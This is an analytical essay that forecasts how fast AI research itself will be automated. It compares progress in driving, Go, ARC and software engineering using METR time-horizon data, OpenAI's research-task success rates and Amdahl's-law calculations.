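| Engineering | Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | People still review much of it |
| Running experiments | From 3 to 52 times faster training code in under a year | Somebody has to set the goal, and chips are limited |
| Choosing what to try | From 51% to 64% on researchers' wrong turns | Agents abandon good ideas after weak tests |
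| Judging results | AI reviewers find many of the faults that experts find | They don't pick out the most serious ones |

AI has progressed much faster at engineering and well-defined experiments than at driving. Tesla's software took about 20 months to double its time horizon, while agents went from helping with code to writing most of it in little more than a year. The best models had reached time horizons of about 17 hours by April 2026, but METR's tasks don't give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so they can't show whether that pace has continued.

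Long tasks without supervision are a more plausible candidate for a stall like the one in driving. The interventions in OpenAI's data resemble the disengagements that Tesla drivers record, and Karpathy's concern about nines of reliability applies here too. But success on these tasks has been rising. At Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the results.

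Choosing problems and judging results are the parts of AI research most likely to stall. Two models in two setups made similar mistakes, and more time probably wouldn't have helped, since the agents with time left didn't use it well. But Kirgis and colleagues measured this skill at only one point, which doesn't show how fast it is improving. Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse in their tests without its reasoning mode, so at least one kind of improvement does help. The skill looks more like computer use, which began far behind in METR's comparison, than like driving, which improved slowly, though nobody has enough data to be sure.

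AI research can speed up while people still make the main decisions, so even a real stall in AI's judgement might not hold back the rest of the work for some time. Favaro and Clark argue that most AI progress is incremental and that choosing a direction takes up only a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5%, under Amdahl's law people's output could rise twentyfold before their judgement became the limit, provided there were enough chips for the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues agree that nobody knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from AI assisting people, and that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

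How long that can continue is less clear. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in the conclusion. A one-time jump in speed would fit its data about as well as a loop that keeps accelerating. In November, all six contributors to the AI Futures Project's latest forecast said they expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, with research taste matching that of the best people at an AI company. They based this update largely on METR's figure, which measures well-specified tasks and provides little evidence about taste.

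Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. A second set of results would begin to show how quickly AI's research judgement is improving. But a poor result from Fable 5 would be hard to interpret, because Anthropic deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

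## Which past domain best predicts the pace of automating AI research

The record of automated AI research is too short to show whether AI's weak judgement will improve quickly or stall, so forecasters often base their estimates on the pace of progress in an older domain. Driving is a common choice.

Brooks uses driving to set an earliest date for AGI rather than a pace for research. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, more loosely compares the mood of the AI industry in early 2025 to that of the self-driving industry in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans, and Lee, a journalist who covered the industry closely, believed large-scale service was near. Eight years later, Waymo's whole fleet was a little over 3,600 vehicles. *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that such forecasts come out too short because the difficulty of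 problems like driving and AGI becomes clear only gradually.

Science is another possible precedent. According to *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, computers took over calculation and some of the coding without dramatically speeding up science. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, explains this kind of result with Amdahl's law. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project, making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. But many of the other delays Blekhman describes don't apply to an AI company. Peer review can take years, for example, but a company doesn't need a journal's approval to use its own discovery.

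### Seven features side by side

People who reject driving as a precedent usually point to one difference, such as the harm a crash does or the small computer in the car. This table compares several.

| Feature | Driving | Robotic manipulation | ARC and Go | Software engineering | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost per attempt | Slow and risky on roads, cheap in simulation | About a minute, plus somebody to reset the objects | Computing time only | Usually minutes of computing | Minutes for a small experiment, about three months for a frontier model |
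| Automatic grading | Crashes and takeovers, but not every bad decision | Good in simulation, harder on real objects | Exact | Good where tests exist | Good for speed and benchmark scores, poor for choosing a direction |
| Existing data | Plenty of ordinary driving, little of rare events | Scarce | Many Go games, few ARC puzzles | Vast | Vast for code, scarce for judgement |
| New hardware | A car for every driver | Robots, and better hands for some jobs | None | None | None to start, more chips for more experiments |
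| Limits on model size and speed | Strict | Strict for fast movements | Loose | Loose | Loose |
| Reliability needed before first use | Very high without a driver | Moderate at a factory station, high in a home | Low | Low if somebody reviews the code | Low for small experiments, high for large runs |
| Value of partial success under supervision | Comfort, but little time saved | Some, especially for slow repetitive work | Little | High | High |

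In all five domains, AI handled familiar cases first and had trouble with unfamiliar ones, such as a flooded street, a puzzle with a new rule or a program unlike anything in its training data. But AI research is unusual because in many respects it is split between two kinds of work. Small experiments resemble ordinary software work, while a frontier training run is more like a road test because it is expensive and slow to repeat.

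Driving and software differ most in how much a supervised system is worth. Suppose a person checks everything the AI does and redoes whatever is wrong. Let v be the time needed to check a task, as a share of the time needed to do it, and let q be the AI's success rate. The person then spends

v + (1 − q)

of the original time, which is a saving only if q is greater than v. A driver who supervises a car has to watch the whole journey, so v is about 1 and even a car that is right 99% of the time saves no labour. Reading a program can be much quicker than writing it. If v is 0.2, an agent is worth using as soon as it succeeds more than a fifth of the time.

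Agents seem to have crossed a threshold of this kind during 2026. In its November report on research acceleration, OpenAI estimates that they completed 13% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks by themselves in March and 35% in October. With v at 0.2, using an agent would have raised the human time on such a task by 7% in March and cut it by 15% in October. Researchers at the company said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, that implies agents make each remaining person about 1.7 times as productive, but the trade was hypothetical.

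### From a likeness to a forecast

A similarity between AI research and a past domain supports a forecast only if there is an explanation of why the shared feature would speed up or slow down progress. Before anyone applies that explanation to a new domain, it also has to fit the domains whose history is already known.

Progress should be faster where attempts require few resources and can be graded exactly, because a model can practise millions of times and learn from every result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that such training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as with a new research direction.

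This explanation fits software and the final period of rapid progress in Go, but not the decades of slow progress before it, when Go already had an exact score. For AI research, it predicts fast progress in making training code more efficient, but it is much less useful for predicting when AI will learn to choose a good research question.

Driving may also have stalled because a car's computer is small, which would make driving a poor precedent for work in a data centre. But robots also fail at jobs they could do slowly, such as plugging in a charger, so limits on a computer's size and speed can't explain every stall in the physical world.

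There are too few cases to choose between explanations like these. Of the domains in the table, driving and robotics have been slow, while ARC and Go (counted together) and software have had periods of very fast progress. Imagine deciding by coin toss whether each of these four cases has some feature. The chance that the feature separates the slow cases from the fast ones perfectly, in either direction, is 1 in 8. With seven such features, the chance that at least one does so is

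1 − (7/8)^7 ≈ 61%

Finding a feature that fits the four cases is therefore very weak evidence that it matters. Several real features fit, including the need for new hardware and the limits on model size, and we can't tell from the four cases which of them mattered.

The choice of past domain depends on how one explains the delay in driving. People who blame hardware will group AI research with software, while those who blame rare situations will group it with driving, because a new research direction has little data almost by definition.

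Software engineering has the most in common with AI research, partly because AI research includes a great deal of it. The record of automating software engineering therefore directly measures how fast that part of AI research has been automated, but it is only an analogy for the rest.

The software record also comes from unusually tidy work. METR acknowledges that its software tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and seldom penalize mistakes. The tasks do show how quickly AI is improving at well-specified programming, so Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* in concluding that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But a frontier training run, unlike most of these tasks, uses scarce chips, involves many people, and can waste weeks of computing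 if somebody makes a mistake.

### Two forecasts from a one-hour horizon

Suppose the best models had a 50% time horizon of one hour in February 2025. This is consistent with Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, which gives 40 minutes for a model released in December 2024 and three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. If the horizon doubles every d months, it will be 2^(m/d) hours after m months.

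| Date | Driving's pace (d = 20) | Software's pace (d = 4) | Measured or estimated on software |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1 hour 14 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | About 3 hours |
| February 2026 | 1 hour 31 minutes | 8 hours | About 12 hours |
| October 2026 | 2 hours | 32 hours | Perhaps 30 to 40 hours |

The driving forecast was far too slow for software. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the February 2026 model, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and even 5 hours is more than three times what driving's pace implied. The October figure is much less certain. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes it from Benjamin Todd, founder of 80,000 Hours, who estimated it from Anthropic's capability index without measuring performance on tasks of that length.

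Extrapolating from software's own past also underestimated its progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20. A model with a horizon of about 12 hours appeared within weeks, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative.

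The next error could be in the opposite direction. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending and that share can no longer grow as quickly.

**Real research tasks.** OpenAI's data make it possible to repeat the comparison on work inside an AI company. Agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, in addition to the 13% and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through the middle of the two bands gives these rough horizons:

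| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October horizon at 50% success almost matches what driving's pace predicted, but only by coincidence. In March, more than a year after the forecast's starting date, agents still had a horizon of under an hour. They were much worse at real research tasks than at METR's software tasks, but were improving nearly as fast. If the gap stays roughly constant, the horizon on real tasks will trail the horizon on software tasks by about 15 months.

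At 80% success, progress does look like progress in driving. Naam finds a similar pattern and estimates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based forecasts are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and says the gap is growing, a pattern one would expect from Karpathy's argument about nines.

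The 19-month figure is very fragile, however, because it depends on extrapolating down to 16 minutes from tasks that take at least two hours. If agents had completed 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the estimated doubling time at 80% success would fall from 19 months to less than 8, while the doubling time at 50% success would barely change. The data are therefore much stronger evidence for fast growth at moderate reliability than for slow growth at high reliability.

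These rates lead to very different dates. The dates below show when agents would complete half of all month-long tasks (about 167 hours of full-time work each) by themselves if each pace continued from October 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 32 hours, from the software forecast | 4 months | Summer 2027 |
| 2.2 hours, on OpenAI's research tasks | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
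| 2.2 hours, on OpenAI's research tasks | 20 months | Early 2037 |

Starting from real research tasks delays the date by less than two years, and assuming driving's pace delays it by another eight. For 80% success, starting from 16 minutes, the date would be 2030 if the doubling time is five months and 2042 if it is 20 months. The seven months of data at 50% success favour spring 2029 over 2037, but that is a short record for extrapolating years ahead.

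The tasks in OpenAI's data came from researchers who had already decided they were worth doing, so even the 2029 date isn't a forecast of when AI research will be fully automated.

### The slowest skill and the date of full automation

AI research requires many skills, and an average success rate can hide large differences between them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that between August and October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks building research infrastructure. Success rates varied even more across OpenAI's narrower categories. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing code to run finished models.

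The low score for code fits poorly with the theory that AI masters easily checked work first, because code that runs models should be relatively easy to test. Perhaps the tasks required knowledge of a large and complicated system, and tests can't supply that knowledge.

Progress on the strongest skill adds little when a project depends on every skill. Suppose a project needs one task from each of these three narrow categories, and failures are independent. Agents would complete all three without help 7% of the time (0.79 × 0.35 × 0.25). Perfect monitoring would raise that to just under 9%, whereas raising the success rate on code from 25% to 50% would double it to 14%.

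Amdahl's law gives the same result for speed. If agents do 90% of a laboratory's labour a hundred times as fast as people, and people supply the research judgement that makes up the other 10%, the laboratory works 9.2 times as fast as before. Doubling the agents' speed raises this only to 9.6, while halving the time people spend on judgement raises it to 17.

Those figures cover only labour. To use nearly ten times as much labour, the laboratory would need more experiments, or much more useful ones. If computing accounts for two-thirds of research input, as in the rough estimate for OpenAI, ten times the labour on the same chips increases research input by a factor of only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

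Cunningham and colleagues describe how an uneven bundle could produce a growth spurt that fades. Suppose a model's computing cost comes from two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, the overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the two processes initially use equal resources, making the second ten times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient. A hundredfold improvement raises the total to 1.98, and improving the second process alone can't raise it past 2. Progress would look explosive for a while, then stall until AI could also improve the first process. Some components also have low limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

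This supports METR's remark that the date and speed of automation will probably depend on how fast AI improves at "the last skills to be automated". If AI improves at coding as fast as it has on software tasks, but at judgement only as fast as it has at driving, full automation won't happen until its judgement is good enough.

But research can speed up long before people are no longer needed. The laboratory with 90% automated labour gets most of its gain while people still make the important decisions. Most of the acceleration at Anthropic came this way, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Software engineering is therefore the best of these precedents for predicting when AI will start to speed up research substantially, but it is a much weaker guide to when people will no longer be needed.

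Progress is also hardest to extrapolate for the skills that are improving most slowly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. In one of the new tests, models designed evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

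When AI's success rate at a task such as designing a useful evaluation is zero, there is no doubling time to measure, and the score is the same whether AI is close to succeeding or very far from it. ARC is a closer precedent for such tasks than driving, since language models scored almost nothing on it for years and then improved very quickly.

Even that precedent gives only a loose forecast. The flat periods lasted about four years for ARC, six for Go and 14 for protein structure, which makes three breakthroughs in 24 years, or one every eight. If the chance is the same each year, a stalled skill would have a 33% chance of a breakthrough within three years. This is probably too high for research judgement, since such judgement has no exact score and the three examples are famous only because their stalls ended.
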